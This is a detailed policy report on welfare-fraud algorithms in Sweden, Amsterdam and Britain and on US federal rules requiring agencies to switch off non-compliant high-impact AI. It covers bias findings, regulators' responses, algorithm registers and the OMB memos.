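The last two columns can seem to contradict each other. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 applicants. The model flags 100 people in the first group, 60 of them correctly, and 40 in the second, 20 of them correctly. A flag is more reliable in the first group, at 60 per cent against 50, but 40 people there face a needless investigation, compared with 20 in the second. An agency that wants to find mistakes will tend to look at how reliable the flags are, while an honest applicant cares more about the chance of being investigated needlessly.

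The result for women is the hardest to defend. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and its selections of women were correct less often. Lighthouse also found that the other three groups made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people who made mistakes in the random sample. This weakens the argument the agency could make for those groups, that the model selected people whose mistakes were easier to find. The model was more likely to miss mistakes by men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and higher earners.

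The study had limits, which its authors acknowledge. The data were seven years old at publication, and the agency refused to supply newer figures. The journalists never saw the code or the list of inputs, so they could not explain why the differences arose. Because they had a separate table for each characteristic, they could not check combinations, such as how the model treated women with a foreign background. The number of people selected was also small, roughly one in 190 of the about 978,000 who applied in 2017.

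Försäkringskassan had designed its own fairness test after the inspectorate's criticism. A group failed the first step if the model doubled or halved its share relative to the random sample, or changed it by more than 30 percentage points. For a group that failed, the second step compared its share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes found. If the gap exceeded 10 points, the legal department decided whether the agency could use the model anyway. When the journalists ran the 2017 data through the test, only people with higher education failed the first step, and every group passed the second. According to Lighthouse, the thresholds would let the model select nearly four times as many women as men.

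The journalists also questioned how much fraud there was to find. The agency estimated that parents intentionally cheated it of SEK 800 million a year. It based that figure on a random sample of applications, counting any with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud without checking whether the parent had meant to deceive. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as intentional. A threshold of four days would have cut the share to just over 6 per cent. The agency used the scale of fraud to justify both the model and the secrecy around it, so this weakens the case for both.

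The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that the model was more accurate than random selection and that an investigation was not a disadvantage, because a human always made the final decision. In November 2024 it told Computer Weekly that its use of the model was entirely lawful.

### The regulator's questions and the withdrawal

Amnesty International called for an immediate end to the system that month, but the agency kept using it. In February 2025 Anna Tenje, the minister for social insurance, answered a question from an opposition MP about the reports. In her reply, Socialdepartementet's *Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (2025), she pointed out that staff checked every flagged case by hand before deciding it. She said she assumed the agency applied the law correctly, and did not announce a review of the model.

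On 19 June 2025, almost seven months after the articles appeared, the data protection authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), opened an inspection. Its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cited the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons. IMY asked whether the agency used AI to select parents for checks, what data it used and about how many people, and whether it had assessed the privacy risks. IMY wanted answers by 22 August and planned to ask more precise legal questions later. It warned that it could issue a reprimand, order changes or in some cases impose a fine.

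In its reply of 5 September, Försäkringskassan confirmed that it had used a machine learning risk profile but said it had withdrawn it a little over a month earlier, around the end of July and some six weeks after IMY's letter. It had no current plans to use the profile again for this benefit. On 18 November IMY closed the case in a two-page decision that did not rule on whether the model had been lawful. IMY saw no reason to investigate further because the data processing it had intended to examine had ended.

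The agency and the regulator described the withdrawal differently. IMY's lawyer Måns Lysén said the agency had taken the system out of use during the inspection, and that any risks had ceased. Computer Weekly asked the agency for its reasons and reported the answer in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. A spokesperson did not mention the inspection and said the agency had stopped using the profile so that it could check whether it complied with the new EU AI Act. The agency did not plan to bring the profile back because it now received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate.

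Both accounts may be true. The AI Act was bringing in new duties for systems of this kind, and an employer's record that a parent was at work is much better evidence of a wrong claim than a statistical profile. But the agency had known about the act for at least a year, and had defended the model against an inspectorate, its own data protection officer and the press. It then stopped using the model within weeks of a letter from IMY, which could impose a ban. This suggests that the letter at least affected the timing, though there is no direct evidence that it did, and IMY did not claim to have caused the withdrawal.

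### What IMY left undecided

The quick result in Sweden spared applicants further risk from the model, whereas an Austrian-style ban could have led to years of appeals. But the case ended without a finding on more than a decade of use. Parents whom the model had wrongly flagged did not learn whether the agency had treated them lawfully, and many did not know that software had selected them.

IMY could have continued its inquiry. The Dutch regulator fined the tax authority for practices that had already stopped, and IMY had itself listed a reprimand among the possible outcomes. It makes sense for a regulator with limited staff to turn to systems that still pose a risk, but this means an agency can end an awkward inquiry by switching off a model before replying. IMY had asked about the agency's current practice, which no longer included the model by the time the agency replied.

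The Swedish case also left open whether selecting someone for investigation can be an automated decision under Article 22. In the Austrian case, judges asked whether a score decisively shaped an adviser's decision. In Sweden, a high score opened an investigation without any human judgement. If a delayed payment affects a parent significantly, that step might have been an automated decision, even though an official later decided on the benefit. The agency's claim that an investigation is not a disadvantage weighs against this reading. A ruling would have been relevant to many fraud models in Europe, because most of them choose whom to investigate and leave the final decision to staff.

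The inspection also covered only one benefit. Lighthouse describes this model as one of several the agency used. IMY's decision does not stop the agency from using machine learning elsewhere or building a new model for parents. The agency said only that it had no plans "at the moment" to bring the old profile back.

### A wider legal basis for the next model

In her February 2025 answer, Tenje explained that Sweden's parliament had since changed chapter 114 of the Social Insurance Code, which now expressly supports the agency's use of personal data in checks, including data analysis and case selection. The Austrian regulator's main objection, that no statute clearly authorised the profiling, would therefore be harder to make in Sweden. Even with an express legal basis, a particular model could still discriminate or use more data than it needs.

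A government inquiry has proposed going further by extending the use of data analysis to prevent and detect errors at Försäkringskassan and the pensions agency. Under the proposals in its report, *Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (roughly, "a data boost against errors, cheating and absence"), staff could process sensitive data, such as health information, when the purpose required it. The inquiry recommends requiring documentation as a safeguard, and keeping methods, models and risk factors secret if disclosing them would harm the checks.

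Sweden's national human rights institute, Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, opposed the data analysis proposals in February 2026. In *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (2026), it accepts that better data can help people receive the right benefits. But it objects that the inquiry leaves the agencies to work out how to avoid discrimination and does not discuss what happened with earlier models, including the one Försäkringskassan had just withdrawn. It also found no proper analysis of the AI Act, although the new systems might count as high-risk under it. Since December 2025 Swedish authorities have been able to share more personal data with one another, which makes more data available for any future model.

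The institute warns that secrecy would make supervision harder. The journalists were able to find the differences between groups without seeing the model because a second public body held the results and released them. The proposed secrecy is aimed at methods and risk factors, so outcome data might remain available. If agencies or courts interpreted the secrecy broadly, outsiders could lose access to the kind of evidence that led IMY to open its inspection.

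## Amsterdam and Britain: tests, public registers and two different decisions

In Sweden, journalists had to get old data from an inspectorate before they could measure how a fraud model treated different groups. Amsterdam and the British government tested their own machine-learning models for welfare fraud, and both found bias. Amsterdam stopped its model, Smart Check, in November 2023 after a short pilot. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found disparities in a model that screens requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age with little or no income. The DWP was still using that model in April 2026.

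### How Smart Check scored an application

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. The investigation may delay the first payment. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms, reports that more than half of these welfare investigations find no wrongdoing.

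The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' first selection of applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. Officials projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 characteristics, including whether the person had applied for or received benefits before, the value of their assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background.

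The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam whom the city consulted, was concerned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with more fraud.

The city therefore needed a definition of fairness to test against. It chose one under which people from different groups would be wrongly investigated at similar rates. A model can meet this standard and fail another, as the Swedish data showed.

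### The benefit recipients who said no

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council is a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city on welfare. Officials first showed it the plan in autumn 2021, and after it criticized the plan, the city used fewer characteristics and removed age. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights "and should be discontinued".

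They argued in their letter that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. A rate that low does produce many false alarms, but caseworkers were already choosing from the same applicants, so the argument is an objection to investigating many people by any method. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, had a fear more specific to software, that officials could hide "behind digital walls" and make their errors harder to correct.

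Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were afraid of another scandal like the one over childcare benefits. The city went ahead, which it was entitled to do because the advice was not binding.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, raised a different objection. He wrote that officials could balance the error rates for migrants as a whole and still treat migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, unfairly. Each correction would leave smaller groups that nobody had checked. He also thought it illegitimate to use records of past behaviour to judge what a citizen would do next.

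### Bias before launch and the reweighting

The city ran the first version in May 2022 and found heavy bias. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality out of the model had not prevented the bias against non-Western applicants, presumably because other characteristics in the data tend to vary with nationality.

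The developers also measured the caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records hold 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with serious errors, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them with such errors. A model trained on these records will link errors with characteristics common among the non-Western applicants. To prevent this, the team can count each non-Western error as two-thirds of a case and each Western error as one and a half cases. The 60 non-Western errors then count as 40, equal to the 40 correct applications in that group, and the 40 Western errors count as 60, equal to the 60 correct ones. Errors now make up half the weighted cases in both groups,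 so the model is less likely to treat nationality, or anything that varies with it, as a warning sign.

In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. It also appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. De Koning said the team could continue "because it was fair".

### The live pilot

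The city scheduled the pilot for April to July 2023, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the public Algorithm Register. Elected city council members heard about it only in March. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were presenting a finished plan rather than asking for the council's consent.

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a person also reviewed each one. The city had set two tests for the model: it had to treat applicants without bias, and it had to detect problems better and more fairly than caseworkers did.

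It failed both. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the model flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a difference the city had not looked for.

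The journalists could check this because the city was unusually cooperative. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law barred officials from sharing real applicants' records. So the journalists sent the city their code, and officials ran it on the real data and returned the totals.

The team fitted its correction to old investigations of people who had already attracted suspicion, but the live model scored everyone who applied, so the correction may not have held for new applicants. Whatever the cause, good laboratory results had not predicted how the model behaved in use. In the Austrian case, judges accepted a job seeker model partly because of its planned safeguards. Amsterdam's experience suggests that a live trial can add a lot to such plans.

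### Who ended it

De Koning and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, although he conceded that the city could not be certain the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said that he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with such bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

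No regulator, court or council vote had forced him to act. He had the executive power to run or end the project, and he had to answer to elected councillors in public. He also had little to lose by stopping. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and caseworkers were still doing the job Smart Check was supposed to take over. Lighthouse says the whole project ended in autumn 2024, so the city may have kept it formally open for some months after the pilot.

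### The case for having tried

Officials had good reasons to try this. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, wanted checks only on people who really needed them. Until 2007 the department had visited every applicant at home. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that when the city dropped the model, it went back to having caseworkers select applicants for checks, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. He called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

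Their criticism is fair about the caseworkers. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare checks and has postponed it several times. But the criticism is a weak argument against the decision to stop, because Smart Check had to be better than the existing method to justify its costs and risks, and in the pilot it was not. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council didn't need the comparison to know that caseworkers discriminated. She said her group had always pointed this out.

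By March 2025 Bodaar had ruled out using AI again to evaluate welfare applicants. He thought the city had perhaps been unwise to start with such a complicated system.

### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

People who qualify for Universal Credit wait weeks for their first payment, so many ask for an advance, a loan repaid from later payments. Applicants once had to attend an interview. After DWP let people apply online, the National Audit Office, which audits government departments for parliament, reported some 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) describes the model that DWP introduced in response. It dates the model's start to 2021, but DWP has said it went live in May 2022.

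DWP's staff trained the model on past advance claims. It scores each new request before payment and refers those with high scores to an employee, who can approve the advance, ask for more information or refuse. Employees also receive a random sample of requests with lower scores, without being told which requests scored high. This lets the department compare the requests the model flags with ordinary ones, much as the random sample did in the Swedish study.

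In 2023, DWP was also piloting four other Universal Credit models, designed to detect undeclared partners, undeclared savings, and problems with housing costs and self-employed earnings. Far less is public about them than about the advances model.

### What DWP's own tests found

DWP tested the advances model for fairness before launch. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that this test had found some evidence of bias towards older claimants. DWP had expected this bias, because fraudsters often claim to be over 25 to get a higher payment.

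A second analysis, in February 2024, used results from the model in operation. It found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025). DWP released a partly redacted copy that August, only in response to an information request from a member of the public, and The Guardian reported the findings in December.

In July 2025 DWP published a further assessment. Non-UK nationals were still more likely than UK nationals to have their requests referred, although staff rejected the same proportion of referred requests in both groups. DWP treats the equal rejection rates as a sign that the referrals were equally well founded. But non-UK nationals with a valid request were still more likely to go through a needless check. DWP's reading also assumes that the staff who reject requests are unbiased, which was not true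 of Amsterdam's caseworkers.

The result for people aged 35 and over is harder to defend. The model referred them more often, yet staff were less likely to find those referrals justified. DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain and retest it.

DWP could fully measure only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because it lacked data on the others for many people with high scores. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Amsterdam, by contrast, could compare nationalities and sexes even though its model used neither.

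### The department's defence and its savings

DWP's main argument is that the model never refuses anyone. A spokesperson told Trendall's colleagues that "real people always make the final call" and that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk, presumably compared with random checks. The department also had a fraud problem. It estimates that annual fraud in advances fell to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22, and to no more than £60 million in 2024–25.

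Little of that fall came from the model. Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's permanent secretary, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is about 2,300 rejections a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. Other controls had prevented far more fraud. DWP would not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of building and maintaining the model.

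These figures weaken the case for keeping the model running while DWP repaired it. A year's pause would have risked at most about £1.7 million in direct savings, and staff could have kept checking a random selection of requests during it. However, a referral delays an honest applicant's benefit without taking it away. That is less harmful than a false Robodebt demand, but people who ask for an advance need the money to live on until their first payment arrives.

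### The end of automatic suspensions

DWP did stop one automated practice, in a different system. In May 2020 it set up a Risk Review Team because organised criminals were exploiting looser checks during the pandemic. The team suspended claims already in payment that the department's intelligence unit had marked as high risk, and reviewed the evidence afterwards. *Risky business*, an article by Stevens for welfare advisers, reports 174,000 suspended claims by February 2022, of which the team had restored 5,346. The figures do not show how many of the rest were fraudulent.

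Kate Osamor, an MP, told parliament in January 2022 about 29 constituents, all Bulgarian, who had lost their payments in this way for up to 11 months. DWP said that nationality played no part in the risk scores, but that it could not report the nationality of the people whose payments it had suspended. Another claimant waited six weeks before DWP asked her for any information. She supplied it within days, but six months later she still had no payment. If the department refused to lift the suspension, her only remedy was judicial review, a court case about whether an official has acted lawfully.

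In January 2024 Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, told a committee of MPs, "We used to suspend all the cases and now we don't suspend." He said the department changed its approach after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* presented this as a retreat from AI. But DWP had said in a 2023 reply that the team used data matching, in which software compares a claimant's details with other records, and did not use the advances model.

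DWP therefore went on flagging claims, but a flag no longer meant that payments stopped. For most families this probably mattered more than the accuracy of the software. DWP had made the change administratively and could reverse it just as easily, and the charity Turn2us asked for it to be permanent.

### What auditors, MPs and campaigners obtained

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, returned to the advances model several times. In November 2022 it reported that DWP's work on bias was inconclusive and unpublished, and warned that the secrecy could erode trust in the benefit system. A year later it recommended that DWP examine whether its models delayed or reduced legitimate claims, and for whom. In 2025 it criticised the department for not giving the House of Commons the 2024 analysis, which a member of the public already had.

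Currie and Spring studied 51 information requests about DWP's fraud software, sent between 2018 and 2024 through a public website. DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part. It refused 16 and said it did not hold the information for the other four. The requests produced 44 documents, many heavily blacked out.

After completing the fairness analysis in February 2024, DWP refused it to some requesters, then gave it to another in August. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces both freedom of information and data protection law. For most refusals, DWP relied on an exemption for information that could hamper law enforcement, arguing that fraudsters would adapt.

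This work revealed the disparities, but it required persistence and some legal knowledge, and the people doing it could not order DWP to do anything except disclose information.

### Who could have stopped the model

The work and pensions secretary or Schofield could have switched the model off at any time, as Groot Wassink did in Amsterdam, but they chose to retrain it. The model was already in daily use, the department had a history of large losses to fraud, and there was a human check they could cite when critics raised discrimination. Amsterdam's officials had also said in advance what their model had to achieve and had compared it directly with their own staff. DWP responded to its findings by planning to retrain the model and do more analysis, and does not appear to have committed itself to a level of disparity at which it would stop.

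Parliament could have legislated, but the Public Accounts Committee can only make recommendations. The Information Commissioner had a stronger power, because Britain kept the GDPR's ban on unlawful uses of data after leaving the European Union. In the requests that Currie and Spring studied, the commissioner dealt only with disclosure. The commissioner warned DWP that it risked contempt of court by withholding details of its modelling.

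That leaves the courts, which can act only if someone brings a case. In 2021 the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People and the campaign group Foxglove began preparing a challenge to a DWP algorithm that they suspected of targeting disabled people. They dropped it after three years. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers received a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases and did not see the scores. The campaigners could not show that the algorithm decided anyone's claim, or that it led to unfair investigations of disabled people.

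Hiding the score from employees helps safeguard the final decision, since they cannot defer to a number they never see. It offers less protection against the extra check, because the advances model's score still determines whose request gets one, apart from the random sample. A claimant might build a case on the 2025 finding about age, but would first have to learn that the model had referred them.

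The Home Office, another British department, stopped using a contested tool much sooner. From 2015 it had sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, asked the High Court to review the tool. In August 2020, before the court had ruled, the Home Office withdrew it and said it would redesign the process, without accepting the charity's allegations. Because nationality was openly part of the sorting, the charity did not have to reconstruct the tool's effects from partial data. As with Robodebt, a pending lawsuit was enough to end the system's use, and the government avoided a judgment that would have bound it when it built a replacement.

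### What a register entry contains

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses, with a description of each. In principle, it could spare campaigners years of information requests. The Netherlands launched a national register in 2022, partly because of a parliamentary motion. Since 2021, Britain has had the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in and publish on the government's website.

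Smart Check's entry shows what the Dutch template covers. It describes the system's purpose, the data it used, the role of staff and the steps taken to reduce risk. It also lists the city's impact assessments, links to one of them, gives a contact address and marks the system as out of use since September 2023.

Yet the entry is misleading about what happened. Although the city last edited it in September 2025, it still presents the pilot as current and gives no reason why it ended. It also keeps the claims from before the trial that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and "can assess which applications are worthy of investigation better than a staff member". The pilot contradicted the second claim and cast serious doubt on the first.

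British records similarly describe a tool's purpose, its place in a decision, its data and its risks. DWP published one for the advances model after years of campaigning, but the record mostly repeated what was already known. DWP withheld details in 17 fields, including how much data the model used, how DWP collected and stored that data, and who it shared the data with.

### What agencies may leave out

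The Dutch rules allow similar gaps. According to a government letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, an agency may withhold a risk-selection algorithm, or publish it without its risk indicators, if fraudsters could use the information, but it must be able to justify the exception. The state had made the same argument for keeping SyRI's risk model secret, but it lost the case.

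In Britain the exemptions come from the Freedom of Information Act. Someone refused information under the act can complain to the commissioner, but nobody can complain in that way about a blank field in a transparency record, because publication is government policy and not a legal duty. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework".

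Some secrecy about fraud controls is reasonable, because a list of exact thresholds would help people stay just below them. But error rates by age or nationality would help a fraudster very little, and an outsider would need them to argue for a halt. Registers could require agencies to publish these error rates while letting them withhold the fraud indicators.

### How complete the registers are

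Open State's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) found 610 entries in the Dutch register in December 2024, of which 286 described high-impact algorithms. The campaign group estimated that Dutch public bodies were using or developing about 16,000 high-impact algorithms, which meant fewer than 2 per cent were registered. This rough figure assumes an average of ten for each of 1,600 organisations. The national audit office had put the share of algorithms in the register at 5 per cent. Government ministries were especially slow to register theirs. All 15 together had published 22 entries, and five had published none.

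The register has grown quickly since then. It held 1,000 entries in September 2025, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), and the Algorithm Register listed 1,424 in spring 2026. Even if every entry described a high-impact system, the total would be about 9 per cent of Open State's estimate. In the 2025 letter, Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible, rejected for now a legal duty to register, preferring agreements between public bodies and a framework that auditors could check.

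Government auditors then examined 37 entries from ten national organisations. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises their findings:

- Organisations almost always filled in the administrative fields correctly, but most of the substantive fields departed from the standard.
- The field for weighing pros and cons contained almost nothing but advantages.
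- Two-thirds of the entries left the field for impact assessments empty.
- Outsiders could not follow a third of the descriptions.
- Five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought from suppliers.

Britain's public register had 125 records in April 2026, all but nine published since the start of 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions published 12 of the 125. The increase followed a 2024 instruction that made publication mandatory across central government, which suggests that departments respond to such instructions even when the law doesn't require them to.

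### Whether an entry has ever led to a stop

None of the halts described so far began with a register entry. Amsterdam entered Smart Check in the register before the pilot, but Groot Wassink acted on the pilot's results. De Zwart had seen the city's plans as an adviser, and the journalists obtained the code through a public records request. DWP published its record for the advances model after the disparities had become public, and the model stayed in use.

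Registers may still help indirectly. Currie and Spring found that people who asked DWP for a specific document did better, at least in the early years, than people who asked general questions about its software. If a register entry lists an impact assessment, a journalist or lawyer knows what to ask for. An entry can also show claimants that a system exists, which many of the Swedish parents never learned.

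That advantage disappears when agencies leave their most sensitive systems off the list. Heinen, the Dutch finance minister, told parliament that the benefits service, whose predecessor ran the childcare benefit model, counted 26 groups of high-impact algorithms in 2025 and had published five algorithms. The service blamed new developments and a staff shortage, and planned to publish the rest of its high-impact algorithms by the end of 2026.

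One system missing from the register is designed to help parents. Since 2022 the service has used an algorithm to find people who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In May 2025 the national audit office reported serious flaws. One was that staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the service was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not registered it.

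## The US federal rule that non-compliant AI must be switched off

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI and switch off any "high-impact" use that lacks a set of basic safeguards. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. By contrast, publishing a register entry does not commit a British or Dutch agency to stopping anything. The US shutdown requirement comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, which also sets management rules for agencies. It applies to hundreds of systems at once and does not depend on a complaint, a lawsuit or an investigation.

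When the deadline arrived on 3 April 2026, agencies ended a handful of AI uses and relabeled others so that the rule no longer applied to them. Several departments had published no update by that date.

### What OMB ordered

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the current rule, known as M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. His memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies 365 days to apply these minimum practices to every high-impact use:

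- testing before deployment that reflects real conditions
- an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitoring for harm and for declining performance
- training for the staff who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
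- a way for users and the public to give feedback.

If a use does not meet these standards, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This requirement covers only the part of a system that relies on AI, so an agency could turn off a fraud score and keep paying benefits with the same software.

Vought took the idea from the Biden administration. M-24-10, OMB's 2024 memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required agencies to apply similar practices "or else stop using any AI in their operations that is not compliant". Vought's memo replaced it four months after the deadline for compliance.

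| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Extra time | One extension of up to a year, if OMB agreed | No extensions |
| Who may exempt a use that OMB presumes to be covered | The chief AI officer in person, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", in writing |
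| What OMB receives about that exemption | A report within 30 days | The documentation, on request |

The new memo gave agencies 16 more months and made it easier to exempt a use of AI. It also dropped a duty to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. People who don't know that AI played a part in a decision are unlikely to use the appeal process that the memo still requires agencies to offer.

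### How an agency decides whether the rule applies

Each agency classifies its own systems. Vought listed 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on benefits, detection of fraud against government services, face recognition by police and screening of job applicants. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. The Swedish and British agencies defended their fraud models by saying that a person made the final decision, but in the United States that would not by itself keep a model out of the high-impact category.

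An official can still rebut the presumption that a use is high-impact by writing that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for any decision. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did this often. *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), an article on the government technology news site FedScoop, counted 51 high-impact uses in the department's January inventory and 46 that DHS had presumed to be high-impact but then exempted. DHS exempted one tool from the software company Palantir, which helps immigration officers extract information from criminal records and warrants, reasoning that its output is limited to address data.

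Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, criticises this test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She says AI usually informs a person, so it can be very hard to tell whether its output is the principal basis for what that person does. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her version would cover many trivial tools, but officials would have less room to argue that the rule doesn't apply to a risky one.

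The memo's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. Robodebt and Australia's job-seeker penalties would therefore have been exempt, although they did more damage than most of the machine learning systems described so far. In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments, OMB declined to cover automated decision systems in general because they do not always use AI.

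The rule has separate exemptions for national security. It excludes AI that forms part of a "national security system", a category defined in statute, and intelligence agencies need not apply the minimum practices. The Defense Department must apply them to high-impact AI outside those systems but need not list individual uses in an inventory. Some commenters on the 2024 draft feared that agencies would stretch the national security label to cover policing and immigration tools. OMB answered that federal law limits when an agency may use the label.

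### Waivers, pilots and enforcement

Each agency's head appoints a chief AI officer, who may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must conclude in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must make this decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

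A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices without a waiver if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision to exempt a use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set 3 April 2026 as the deadline for the waiver summaries and told agencies to update their inventories to reflect compliance. Agencies must answer the detailed questions about safeguards only for high-impact uses in full deployment. They may withhold some details, such as those exempt under freedom of information law, but not to hide a violation or avoid embarrassment.

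OMB can ask for an agency's documentation or review its compliance, and it cites two recent statutes as authority for ordering agencies to stop. But M-25-21 sets no penalty. During the 2023 consultation, some commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance, and OMB replied that it saw no need to commit to such consequences in advance. If an agency doesn't switch off its non-compliant AI, the AI stays on until the agency's own leaders, OMB, the president or Congress intervene.

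An affected person has little chance of enforcing the memo in court, because Vought wrote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Other law still applies, so someone who loses a benefit without a fair procedure can, for instance, rely on the constitutional right to due process. That case would be about the decision to end the benefit, not about whether the agency had finished an impact assessment.

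### The purchasing rules

On the same day, OMB issued a companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22. Most federal AI comes at least partly from outside suppliers. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis of the inventories by the think tank Brookings, found that contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the deployed uses for which agencies had given this information. An agency may be unable to test or monitor a supplier's product unless the contract gives it the right to.

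M-25-22 sets conditions on AI procurement. It applies to new tenders since autumn 2025 and to renewals of older contracts, and it requires contract terms that let the agency carry out the minimum practices for high-impact uses. Agencies must also guard against dependence on one supplier, which makes a later halt more realistic because officials hesitate to switch off a product they cannot replace. The president's order to stop using Anthropic's models, by contrast, named a supplier, regardless of how any particular use performed.

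The purchasing check applies only when an agency buys or renews. A system in the second year of a five-year contract may not face it until the contract ends, although M-25-21 already requires the agency to discontinue non-compliant AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued its standard AI contract clause only around the end of September 2026, as a departure from the ordinary purchasing regulations. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the draft welcomed it but worried about how it would work in practice.

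### What agencies did at the deadline

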